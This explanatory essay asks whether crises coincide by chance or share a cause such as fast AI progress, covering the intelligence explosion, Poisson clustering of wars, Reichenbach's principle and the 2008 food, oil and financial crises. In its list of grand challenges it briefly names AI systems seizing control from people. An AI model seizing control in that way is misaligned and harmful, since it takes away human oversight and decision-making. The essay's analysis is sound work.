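# Crises with a common cause, crises that coincide by chance, and the case for acting on the driver

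## AI-driven challenges and the two readings of a common cause

Societies sometimes face several crises within the same few years. Often they coincide by chance, as when an unrelated drought, bank failure and disputed election fall in one year. In other cases they share a cause. A long war, for example, can bring food shortages, refugees and heavy public debt. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) may be such a cause. Many researchers expect it to bring new weapons, concentrated power, mass job loss, and disputes over "digital minds", meaning AI systems that may have interests people ought to respect. All of this could come within a decade or so.

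If all four problems do come from faster AI, a society may be worse off than if they had unrelated causes, or it may be better off because it can act on a single cause.

### Challenges, crises and drivers

A challenge is a development that forces hard, consequential decisions on a society. Cheap DNA synthesis is an example, because someone has to decide who may order which sequences. A challenge becomes a crisis only if the response fails or comes too late. A crisis cluster is a set of several crises under way in the same period. The cluster is coincidental if the crises have independent causes and overlap by chance. It is a common-cause cluster if one underlying cause produces all of them or makes each of them more likely.

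A driver is a common cause that changes over time and whose pace affects when each crisis arrives. An earthquake that knocks out a city's power, water and hospitals is a common cause but hardly a driver, because it is over in a minute. AI capability rises over months at a varying pace, so it makes sense to ask what a different pace would do.

Response capacity is how many challenges decision-makers and institutions can deal with at once, and how fast. A legislature that copes well with five hard questions over fifty years may fail badly if it has to deal with the same questions in three years.

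### The intelligence explosion

The idea that AI progress could become very fast goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked alongside Alan Turing. In 1965, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

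The term "intelligence explosion" now usually means a period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, describes years of progress squeezed into months or less. The speedup would come largely from a bigger research workforce. Only some thousands of people work on frontier AI research, but a company can run many copies of AI systems in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more. Each generation of systems would help build a better one.

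Observers disagree about how far this has already gone. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tool use, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The best recent evidence concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Its researchers found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The researchers ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and their best guess was that AI itself had caused much of the acceleration.

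That looks like more than an ordinary productivity tool, though a doubling is still well short of an explosion. The result may hold only for well-specified tasks that a program can grade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

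### A century in a decade

Good wrote about machines improving machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that fast, automated research would probably deliver a century's worth of progress in the rest of technology in less than ten years.

The argument depends on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the research effort that AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models rose 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell about tenfold. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth has little effect on the total. Once it does as much as all human researchers together, the total begins to grow at something like AI's rate.

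MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in total research effort over the ten years, or roughly one doubling a year. This allows for diminishing returns, which arise because the easy discoveries go first and because people working in parallel get in one another's way. Experiments, drug trials and laboratory equipment will slow progress further, so to be cautious they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is about a thousand times the higher requirement.

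With a margin that wide, the exact growth rates do not matter much, but the forecast does depend on two assumptions. The first is that AI reaches parity with human researchers, which they consider fairly likely within a decade or two. The second is that abundant thinking can make up for slow experiments, through better simulations and better-chosen trials. The forecast is also conditional on developers continuing to scale up AI, with no collective agreement to slow down.

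Some commentators have since shortened their timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that early in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled significantly affects the value of present and future life. Their list includes AI systems seizing control from people; engineered pathogens, drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals; automated armies and bureaucracies that would let a handful of people rule; and ways of locking in one regime's values. It also includes the legal and moral status of digital minds, claims on resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, persuasion strong enough to damage public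 reasoning, great new wealth that a society could fail to share, and challenges nobody has thought of yet.

Mass job loss is included under economic concentration, where income shifts from workers to the owners of capital and land, rather than having its own entry. GovAI explicitly names large-scale labor disruption, along with AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, as a risk that could arrive faster than society can adapt.

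Much of the list has little to do with AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. Space law and missile defence would trouble governments even without AI, but later and over a longer period. AI changes when these questions come up and in what order, which is the reason to treat AI capability as a driver and not just as another item on the list.

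### Why speed alone is not the trouble

Faster technological change is a problem because human thought, elections and treaties mostly cannot speed up with it. If every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order, with the same results.

To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis, the thirteen-day standoff in 1962 over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, would last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite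 different and filled with far more risks". In another version of the thought experiment, events happen at their actual speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions run on fixed schedules. Political terms last years, and treaties can take years to negotiate. If technology advanced ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would span forty years' worth of progress at the current pace. Even in an emergency, procedure sets a minimum delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why, in 2020, it held the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

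A mismatch of this kind may already exist between AI companies and everybody else. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much research labour has increased. AI capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so doubling the overall pace means improving the methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. On a simple model that weights the two about equally, labour has to go up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find over time, so she estimates the increase at roughly tenfold. It is as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every one available to a parliament trying to follow their work. Cotra calls the number very uncertain, and it applies to labour, while the pace of capability progress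 has only doubled.

Public attention is limited too. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, describes one week of November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart, and a Stanford physicist posted a new proposal about quantum gravity. Any of these would have led the news a few years earlier, but that week they competed for space. Although none of them was a crisis, warnings about a new pathogen or a power grab would have to compete with them for attention.

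### The pessimistic reading

On the pessimistic reading, a common cause makes challenges arrive together and keep arriving. Unrelated crises seldom coincide, and when they do, they pass without causing new ones. After a drought and a bank failure, for example, the rains return and another bank buys the failed one. If AI progress is the common cause, each acceleration brings forward all the challenges that depend on it, and more follow for as long as progress continues. Getting through a danger once may not end it either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that catastrophic misuse of AI could happen at very different stages of its development.

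This reading is right only if the challenges depend on roughly the same parts of AI capability and arrive close enough together to exceed response capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than drug development or high-energy physics, so some of the century's problems would reach governments well before others.

Response capacity must also fail to keep up with the driver. This is the least certain condition, because AI could help people meet the challenges it brings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers might help a great deal, but they still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit the response. They also point out that some challenges will arrive before the AI that could help with them.

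### The optimistic reading

On the optimistic reading, a common cause is an advantage because acting on it can help with every crisis at once. No single measure prevents a drought, a bank failure and a disputed election, but if faster AI is behind the new weapons, the lost jobs and the quarrel over digital minds, slowing it would give people more time to deal with all of them, including any that nobody has foreseen. MacAskill and Moorhouse include slowing the intelligence explosion among their proposals for this reason, and GovAI wants policymakers to develop the ability to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

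Acting on the driver requires someone who can change the pace of AI development and sustain that change while rivals have strong incentives to press on. The first signs are not encouraging. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow the improvement of their models. Chan and Huamani reported that METR, which was assessing Anthropic at the time, found the company improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

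Delay must also do more good than harm. It helps little if nobody uses the time to prepare, and it holds back medicines and wealth along with weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that people would struggle to keep up with a compressed century, not that it would be worse than an ordinary one.

### How both can be true

The pessimistic reading is about what happens if nobody intervenes, and the optimistic reading is about what an intervention could achieve. Both rely on many challenges depending on a common cause, and the more tightly they depend on it, the stronger the case for each reading.

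Either condition can still fail without the other. A giant volcanic eruption would ruin harvests, ground aircraft and drain public budgets across whole continents, and nobody can slow a volcano. A driver might also be easy to slow but bring challenges so far apart that there is no need to slow it. For AI, the worrying combination is a driver that brings everything forward at once and that no government or company can hold back. In that case, a society would be better off if its four problems had four unrelated causes. If people can hold the driver back long enough to use the time, a common cause may be better.

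## Crises that coincide by chance

Unrelated crises can cluster in time by chance, and they do so more often than most people expect. In such a cluster, the start of one crisis makes the start of another neither more nor less likely. Anyone who suspects a common cause behind a bad few years first needs to know how often chance alone would produce such a period.

### Why independent events bunch

The standard model is the Poisson process, named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. Events happen at a constant average rate, and the time since the last one has no bearing on when the next will come. The model suits anything that has many opportunities to happen and a small probability of happening at each. *Predictions of War Duration* (2025) derives the formula in this way for wars. If there are n potential conflicts, each with a small probability p of breaking out in a given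 year, the average number of outbreaks is λ = np. The probability of exactly k outbreaks is then

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1).

Suppose a country faces ten kinds of crisis, such as droughts, bank failures and epidemics. Each kind starts once every 20 years on average, independently of the others. Together they produce one crisis every two years on average, so λ = 1 for a two-year window. The formula gives a 37% chance of no new crisis in the window, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and about 8% of three or more.

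A century contains 50 such windows, each with an 8% risk of a cluster. The chance that none of them has a cluster is 0.92 to the 50th power, or roughly 1.5%. At least one cluster in a century is therefore about 98% likely, and the average is four. If the three crises must be of different kinds, so that three droughts would not count, the figures fall only to 6% per window and 96% per century.

The average gap between one crisis and the next is two years, but 22% of gaps are shorter than six months and 8% are longer than five years. Chance alone can produce gaps this uneven, though it would not easily explain crises that arrived regularly every two years.

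The same arithmetic applies to a real case from July 2014, when three passenger planes crashed within eight days. The statistician David Spiegelhalter's *Another tragic cluster but how surprised should we be* (Significance, 2014) counts 91 crashes of commercial flights carrying at least 18 passengers in the previous ten years. At that rate, an eight-day window would contain 0.2 crashes on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 1,000. But nobody had picked out that week in advance, and ten years contain 456 separate eight-day windows. The chance that at least one of them has three crashes is 41%, or 59% if the window may start on any day. The causes were also unconnected. StatsChat's *Air flight crash risk* (2014) describes two different types of accident and one deliberate shooting.

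### Testing for more than chance

Since chance produces clusters, a single bad spell is weak evidence about its cause, and a long record is more informative. The usual test divides the record into equal periods, counts the events in each, and compares the variance of the counts (their average squared distance from the mean) with the mean. In a Poisson process the two are equal, so their ratio should be close to 1. Six years with one crisis each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, which is too regular for chance. Six years with 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 and 0 crises also have a mean of 1, but their variance is 2. If a long record shows a ratio that high, the crises cluster more than a constant rate would explain.

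The ratio does not depend on the order of the periods, so it would be the same if the two bad years were far apart. In their study of political violence, *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2026) therefore also measured how strongly the count in one five-year period correlated with the count in the next. They then shuffled the periods 10,000 times to see how often a random order produced a correlation at least as strong.

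Any such test is weak when there are few events. For a century of yearly counts, the ratio varies by about 0.14 either way by chance alone, so a value of 1.2 is poor evidence of clustering. Seismologists faced this problem after very large earthquakes struck Sumatra in 2004, Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011. Daub, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2012), in *Are megaquakes clustered?*, found that in general they could not tell the past century's record from a random process. But such tests often miss real clusters, as Dimer de Oliveira (2012) showed in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*. The study generated thousands of artificial 110-year records designed to contain bursts of earthquakes. A standard test on the gaps between earthquakes detected the bursts in only about 40% of the records, and a test on counts in about 20%. The best test reached 80%, but it assumed that the researcher already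 knew the true long-run rate.

Loose definitions also distort the record, because what counts as a "crisis" is partly a matter of judgement, unlike an earthquake's magnitude. If observers are quicker to call something a crisis when they are already worried, they will record false clusters. Splitting one large crisis into its parts also creates false clusters, while merging separate crises hides real ones. Better record-keeping in later centuries makes later events look closer together, so Jochim and Bornholdt repeated their check after removing changes slower than a century.

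### Wars since 1500

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson was among the first to try this on human conflict. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), he used a list compiled by the political scientist Quincy Wright to count how many wars began in each year from 1500 to 1931. There were 299 outbreaks in 432 years, an average of 0.69 a year.

| Wars starting in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
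|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| Number expected from the Poisson formula | 216.2 | 149.7 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

The fit is close, and the ratio of variance to mean is 1.09, within the range expected from chance. Wars can still have reasons. Richardson compared them to marriages, whose yearly totals follow statistical patterns although a biographer can explain why any two people married. If many quarrels might lead to war and each has its own causes, the total number of wars can look random.

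The result changed when Richardson divided the same 432 years into eight blocks of 54 years. The ratio rose to 3.56, and chance would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand tries. The block from 1716 to 1769 had 16 outbreaks, and the one from 1824 to 1877 had 54. Yearly counts had hidden the difference, he wrote, much as fat and lean "become inconspicuous when the meat is minced". Chance may account for the year in which a war began, while something slower made some generations more warlike than others. A common cause of that kind would be easy to miss in a record of a few decades.

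The counts also depended on how wars were defined. Richardson counted the First World War as five wars, following its division on Wright's list, which helps explain why 1914 is one of the four years with four outbreaks. He also tried his own list, based on the number of dead instead of legal or political importance. It had 63 small wars, revolts and other deadly quarrels between 1820 and 1929, and their starting dates also fitted the Poisson formula.

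Modern data on wars between states show a similar pattern. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The gaps between their starting dates ranged from 0 to 18 years and averaged 1.91, and he could not distinguish them from a Poisson process. Ten of the largest wars, those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939. To test whether chance could explain this cluster, Clauset kept the real starting dates and repeatedly reassigned the death tolls at random. About 11% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least that violent, and 62% contained a relative peace like the one after 1940, which had five large wars in 64 years.

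An 11% chance is too high to rule out coincidence, but it does not prove it. Clauset's method uses only dates and death tolls, so it does not test the other evidence historians use to trace the Second World War to the settlement after the First. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from chance. Worldwide totals can also hide offsetting changes if Europe grew more peaceful while wars became more common elsewhere.

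Violence within countries is sometimes far from random. In 11 of the 13 historical records that Jochim and Bornholdt examined, covering ancient Greece and Rome, Byzantium and various European countries, the ratio of variance to mean lay between 0.89 and 1.35. The ratio was 8.56 for wars within China and 19.34 for deadly riots in the United States. In both countries, bad periods tended to follow bad periods, even after the correction for slow changes. A constant rate cannot explain this clustering, but we cannot tell from the counts alone whether the events shared a cause or set one another off.

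### National shocks since 1970

To study many kinds of crisis together, researchers merged six databases of shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019, including the disaster database EM-DAT and the Global Terrorism Database. The shocks included floods, earthquakes, epidemics, currency crises, industrial accidents and armed conflict. The researchers counted every pair of shocks that struck the same country in the same year, so a country with a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in one year contributed three pairs.

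Such pairs became more common around the world until 2000. After that they levelled off in the Middle East and Africa and declined everywhere else. Asia had the highest peak, at nearly 1.75% of the theoretical maximum, in which every country would suffer every type of shock every year. The other regions peaked between 0.5% and 1%. The trend since 2000 is hard to reconcile with the common view that the world's crises are becoming steadily more interconnected, although better reporting may have affected both the rise and the levelling off.

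Even the rise before 2000 is not evidence of a link between the shocks. If floods and currency crises each strike a country in one year out of ten, independently, they will coincide in 1% of years. If both become twice as common, they will coincide in 4%, still without any connection. Terrorist attacks appear in the three most frequent pairs of shock types, but they are also by far the most numerous shock in the data. To find a link, one would have to compare the number of pairs with the number expected by chance, given how often each shock occurs.

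### What a government can do about a chance cluster

In the ten-crisis example, a two-year window with three or more new crises doesn't change the odds for the next window. The average is still one new crisis, and the chance of fewer than three is still 92%. The old crises may continue, but new ones start at the usual rate. A quiet spell is no more likely either, though gamblers tend to expect one after a run of bad luck. The year of the three plane crashes illustrates this. According to StatsChat's *How dangerous was flying this year?* (2014), there had been 20 crashes of commercial flights with at least 14 passengers by late December 2014, the lowest number on record, although the death toll was about four times that of 2013.

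This makes it easy to credit measures that had no effect. A government that sets up a crisis ministry after two bad years will probably see things improve whether or not the ministry helps.

Prevention is slow because the crises share no single process that could be slowed down, so each kind needs its own remedy. If the country abolished one of its ten kinds of crisis, the other nine would be as likely as before, and the chance of a cluster in a given window would fall only from 8% to about 6%. Halving the original 8% chance would take several separate programmes that together cut the total rate of new crises by about a quarter.

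Spare response capacity works better. If each crisis lasts two years, a government that can handle two at once will be overstretched about 8% of the time, and one that can handle three about 2% of the time. Reserve funds and staff who can move between emergencies are useful whichever crises coincide, and the government can expect to rebuild its reserves once the cluster has passed.

### The pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine

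The years 2020 to 2022 show how hard it can be to call a cluster of crises coincidental. The COVID-19 pandemic began with a virus, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a political decision, but their effects soon combined. The pandemic had disrupted supply chains and led governments to spend heavily, and the war then disrupted energy and food markets. Northeastern Global News (2025) treats the two as independent challenges that together raised energy prices, worsened the cost-of-living crisis and caused widespread shortages. A family could not tell how much of its heating bill was due to each. However, the definition concerns what caused the crises, and crises with different causes can do the same damage.

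It is less clear whether the pandemic and the war had fully separate origins. In October 2025 the former German chancellor Angela Merkel said that the pandemic had affected Vladimir Putin's decision to invade. *Former German chancellor links COVID-19 to Russia's decision to attack Ukraine* (Bondarieva and Pohorilov, 2025) reports her argument that Putin's fear of infection had prevented face-to-face talks and made compromise harder. Merkel is not a disinterested witness; DW points out that she had a decisive influence on European policy towards Russia. But others also suspected a connection. Coda Story describes a dispute among analysts over whether Putin had planned the war for years or had lost touch with reality during two years of isolation.

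If Putin would have invaded at about the same time anyway, the cluster was a coincidence. If isolation made him more willing to take the risk, the pandemic was one of the causes of the war, and the two crises were not independent. They would still lack a common cause, because nothing in the dispute suggests that a third factor caused both. The difference matters mainly for prevention, because on Merkel's account, stopping the pandemic early might also have made the war less likely.

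## Common causes told apart from chain reactions and feedbacks

When crises coincide more often than they would by chance, they are probably connected, but not necessarily by a common cause. One crisis may have set off another, or two may have kept making each other worse. A government has to know which, because a measure that stops a chain reaction may do nothing about a common cause.

### Reichenbach's principle

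The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for inferring causes from coincidences in *The Direction of Time*, which his wife Maria edited and published in 1956, three years after his death. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than independent events would:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C is responsible, A and B become independent once we hold C fixed:

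P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The vertical bar means "given that". The same equation must hold when C is absent, and C must make both A and B more likely.

Reichenbach's own example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. If the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of being ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, then each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. They are both ill on 64% of nights with bad food (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of other nights (0.1 × 0.1), so the illnesses are uncorrelated within each kind of night.

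The principle applies to patterns over many nights, so we cannot use it to determine why both actors fell ill on a particular night. When both are ill, there is an 88% chance that the food was bad, so about one time in eight they fell ill separately. Similarly, crises that occur in the same decade may have arisen separately. There may also be more than one common cause. If the actors also share a cold, damp coach, their illnesses will still be correlated on nights when the food is good.

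Two effects can remain correlated even after their only common cause is taken into account. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory process that makes a useful chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant whenever it does so. The chemical and the pollutant are still correlated when we know that the process is running. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists, which is a good reply if the common cause principle is meant as a generalisation about the actual world.

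### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

A more damaging objection for anyone studying crises comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), he argued that two quantities with nothing to do with each other will be correlated if both keep rising. His illustration covers eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
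| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Sea level and the price of bread are both below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. If they were independent, both would be above average in about a quarter of the years instead of half. But they rise for separate reasons, so they have no common cause.

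One reply is that the table does not contain a correlation in Reichenbach's sense. To estimate a probability from frequencies, we need separate draws from a stable process, like balls from an urn, but a high sea level this year makes a high level next year very likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply may also rule out the examples that made the principle attractive, since an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

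Daniel Steel accepted that the correlation was genuine and attributed it to pooling periods with different probabilities. He concluded that the principle does not apply to data with a trend. San Pedro, in a reassessment also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, shows that the correlation vanishes when one holds fixed whether a year falls in the later half of the period. Since a date is hardly a cause of anything, he regards the correlation as purely formal, a product of how we describe the data, and thinks it needs no causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems both with attempts to explain the example away and with attempts to show that it does not matter in practice, and proposed a revised principle.

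Whoever is right about the philosophy, two rising trends are poor evidence of a common cause, and yearly changes are a better guide. In Sober's table, the sea level rises by more than one unit only once, between years 4 and 5, when the bread price rises by four. But the bread price rises that much in three of the seven intervals, so a match would occur by chance 43% of the time.

Looking only at changes can hide a real common cause. If the cause rises smoothly, its effects will too, and removing the trend will also remove the evidence that they are connected. AI capability could be such a cause. If so, researchers could tell it apart from trends that coincide by chance only if they knew how it produces each challenge, or if its pace changed markedly.

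### Stresses, triggers and three pathways

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to classify the links between crises. It uses "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems, such as energy, food and finance, that are causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. The term excludes crises that merely coincide.

In their model, a crisis results from stresses and a trigger. Stresses build up over years or decades and weaken whatever keeps a system stable, until a trigger that arrives within days or months pushes the system into crisis. The researchers compare the system to a ball in a basin. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a knock that would once have left the ball inside now sends it over the rim. In the 2008 financial crisis, the spread of opaque securities based on overpriced houses was a stress, and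 the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger.

Crises in different systems can then become linked along three pathways, which the researchers adapted from a 2018 study of ecosystems by Rocha and colleagues:

- **Common stresses** weaken several systems at once. An ageing population puts more demand on hospitals and also shrinks the workforce.
- **Domino effects** run from one system to the next. Government spending during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, helped set off inflation.
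- **Feedbacks between systems** run in both directions. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse.

Common stresses are common causes in Reichenbach's sense, and domino effects are chain reactions. A feedback is a chain reaction that returns to its starting point. Lawrence and colleagues also include common triggers, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions, which disrupted energy and food at the same time.

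A common trigger makes crises start together, but a common stress only makes them more likely over the same period, and each may still need a trigger of its own. For example, two countries with the same dangerous level of debt can default ten years apart.

Lawrence and colleagues believe that common stresses are at work today. They list large changes under way in the climate, energy, international security, the world economy and information technology, and consider the timing "probably not coincidental". Sober's objection applies here, because five unrelated trends would also look simultaneous to anyone living through them. Lawrence and colleagues also describe specific mechanisms, which are better evidence. For example, as the most accessible fossil fuels run out, extraction takes more energy and so produces more emissions. But many of these mechanisms connect one system to another, so they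 are at least as much evidence of chain reactions and feedbacks as of a shared outside cause.

### The crises of 2008

Three crises came close together in 2008. World food prices had nearly doubled since 2006, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries. Oil climbed from $90 a barrel in January to almost $150 by midyear, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. In September Lehman Brothers collapsed, and banks around the world stopped doing business with one another. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) reconstruct how common causes, chain reactions and feedbacks connected the three crises.

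Easy credit comes closest to being a common cause of the financial crisis and the oil shock. From the 1980s, policymakers encouraged lending and loosened regulation. In the United States, cheap money inflated house prices and encouraged trade in risky mortgage securities. It also financed rapid growth, especially in Asia, which increased the demand for oil when many old oil fields were in decline. By 2008, speculators were using cheap credit to bet on oil as well.

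Expensive oil was in turn a common cause of the food crisis and the financial crisis. It raised farmers' costs and encouraged them to grow crops for fuel instead of food. It also hurt households in the distant suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, where many people drove two hours or more to work. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, more of these households could not afford their homes, and mortgage defaults rose sharply.

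A chain reaction followed. The defaults reduced the value of securities backed by the mortgages, and after Lehman Brothers failed, banks could not tell which others were still sound. Lending fell sharply and world trade collapsed.

The crises also involved feedbacks. High grain prices led Brazil, India, Vietnam and other countries to ban exports, which pushed prices up further. Rising oil prices attracted speculators, whose purchases raised them again. In a feedback that worked the other way, the recession cut demand for oil so sharply that its price fell by nearly $100 a barrel in three months.

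The link from oil to food is much more certain than the link from petrol to mortgages. Farming depends on fuel and fertiliser, so an effect of oil on food is hard to dispute, though researchers disagree about how much financial speculation added to food prices. For the mortgage link, Homer-Dixon and colleagues cite work by the economist James Hamilton on several American cities, where house prices in 2007 held up near the centre and fell where commutes were long. Foreclosures also rose with distance. But many people in the outer suburbs already had precarious finances, which may explain part of the pattern. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the global crisis. They also call it a "provisional hypothesis" that the energy system synchronises crises in other systems. Two cases from the same year, both involving the same oil shock, are weak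 evidence for it.

We can correctly describe the same events as a chain reaction or as the effects of a common cause, depending on which crises we compare. In 2008, trouble spread from energy to food in a chain reaction, while the price of oil was the common cause of the food and banking crises.

### The test by intervention

Correlations often cannot show whether a link is a chain or a common cause. Suppose a drought raises food prices, and the prices cause riots. Droughts and riots will be correlated, but once we know the price of food, the drought gives us no further information about riots. Now suppose that expensive oil raises food prices and also causes mortgage defaults. Food prices and defaults will be correlated, but once we know the price of oil, the price of food gives us no further information about defaults. The first case is a chain and the second has a common cause, but in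 both, two correlated variables become independent when we hold a third fixed. Dates can help, because causes come before effects, but slow stresses seldom have a clear starting date.

Researchers can tell a common cause from a chain reaction or a feedback by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, by the philosopher James Woodward, begins from the common-sense idea that if C really causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. The change has to come from outside the system under study. The fall in oil prices in late 2008 is therefore a bad test of whether oil caused the financial crisis, because the crisis caused the fall.

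An intervention does not have to be deliberate. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a suitably independent causal process with no essential connection to human action. The drought and heat that damaged Russia's crops in 2010 come close to such an intervention. Russia banned grain exports that August, and key grain prices surged within weeks.

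The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates the reasoning with a wet pavement. The season affects both the rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, and either can wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that rain is unlikely, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. Pearl writes each mechanism as a separate equation. To represent turning the sprinkler on, he replaces the sprinkler's usual equation with the fixed value "on" and leaves the other equations alone. The pavement then gets wet, but rain is as likely as before.

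The theatre company shows why this matters. If bad food explains the illnesses, keeping the leading lady healthy, perhaps with home-cooked meals, does nothing for the leading man, who is still ill on 17% of nights. If they both avoid the bad restaurants, each is ill on 10% of nights, and both are ill on 1% of nights, down from 7.3%.

The same record of illnesses could arise if the leading man were catching something from the leading lady. He would be ill on 43% of the nights when she was ill and on 12% of the others, so he would again be ill on 17% of all nights, and both would be ill on 7.3%. Keeping her healthy would then cut his risk from 17% to 12%, and changing restaurants would do nothing. Keeping him healthy does not protect her in either case. A manager with only the sick list could not tell which measure to pay for.

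### Where to act

If crises have a common cause, treating one of them leaves the rest as they were. Before 2008 many countries had run down their grain stores because they trusted world markets to supply them. Larger stores would have softened the food crisis, but they would not have helped a homeowner in Nevada. Lower oil prices would have helped with both food and housing. Tighter credit in earlier years might have reduced both the housing bubble and the demand for oil, while also slowing growth. Sometimes, though, nobody can change the common cause.

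In a chain reaction, stopping an early link protects everything after it, even if the original cause remains. At the end of 2008, central banks injected trillions of dollars and governments nationalised hundreds of failing banks and other firms. This rescue halted the financial crisis by preventing one failure from causing the next, but it left most of the underlying stresses in place. Food prices passed their 2008 level again in late 2010.

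A feedback loop can be broken at any point. An agreement among grain exporters not to impose bans would have helped in 2008 even if it had not affected the weather or the price of oil.

Much of the advice from Lawrence and colleagues suits chain reactions. They recommend buffers, spare capacity and fewer connections at vulnerable points. These measures work when trouble has to spread from one system to another, but not when the same stress reaches each system directly. For example, separating a country's hospitals from its pension funds would not protect either from an ageing population.

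Most real clusters of crises need more than one kind of measure. A common cause usually acts on systems that are already connected, so its effects go on to influence one another. And when a chain reaction branches, the factor at the branching point becomes a common cause of the effects that follow, as the price of oil did in 2008.

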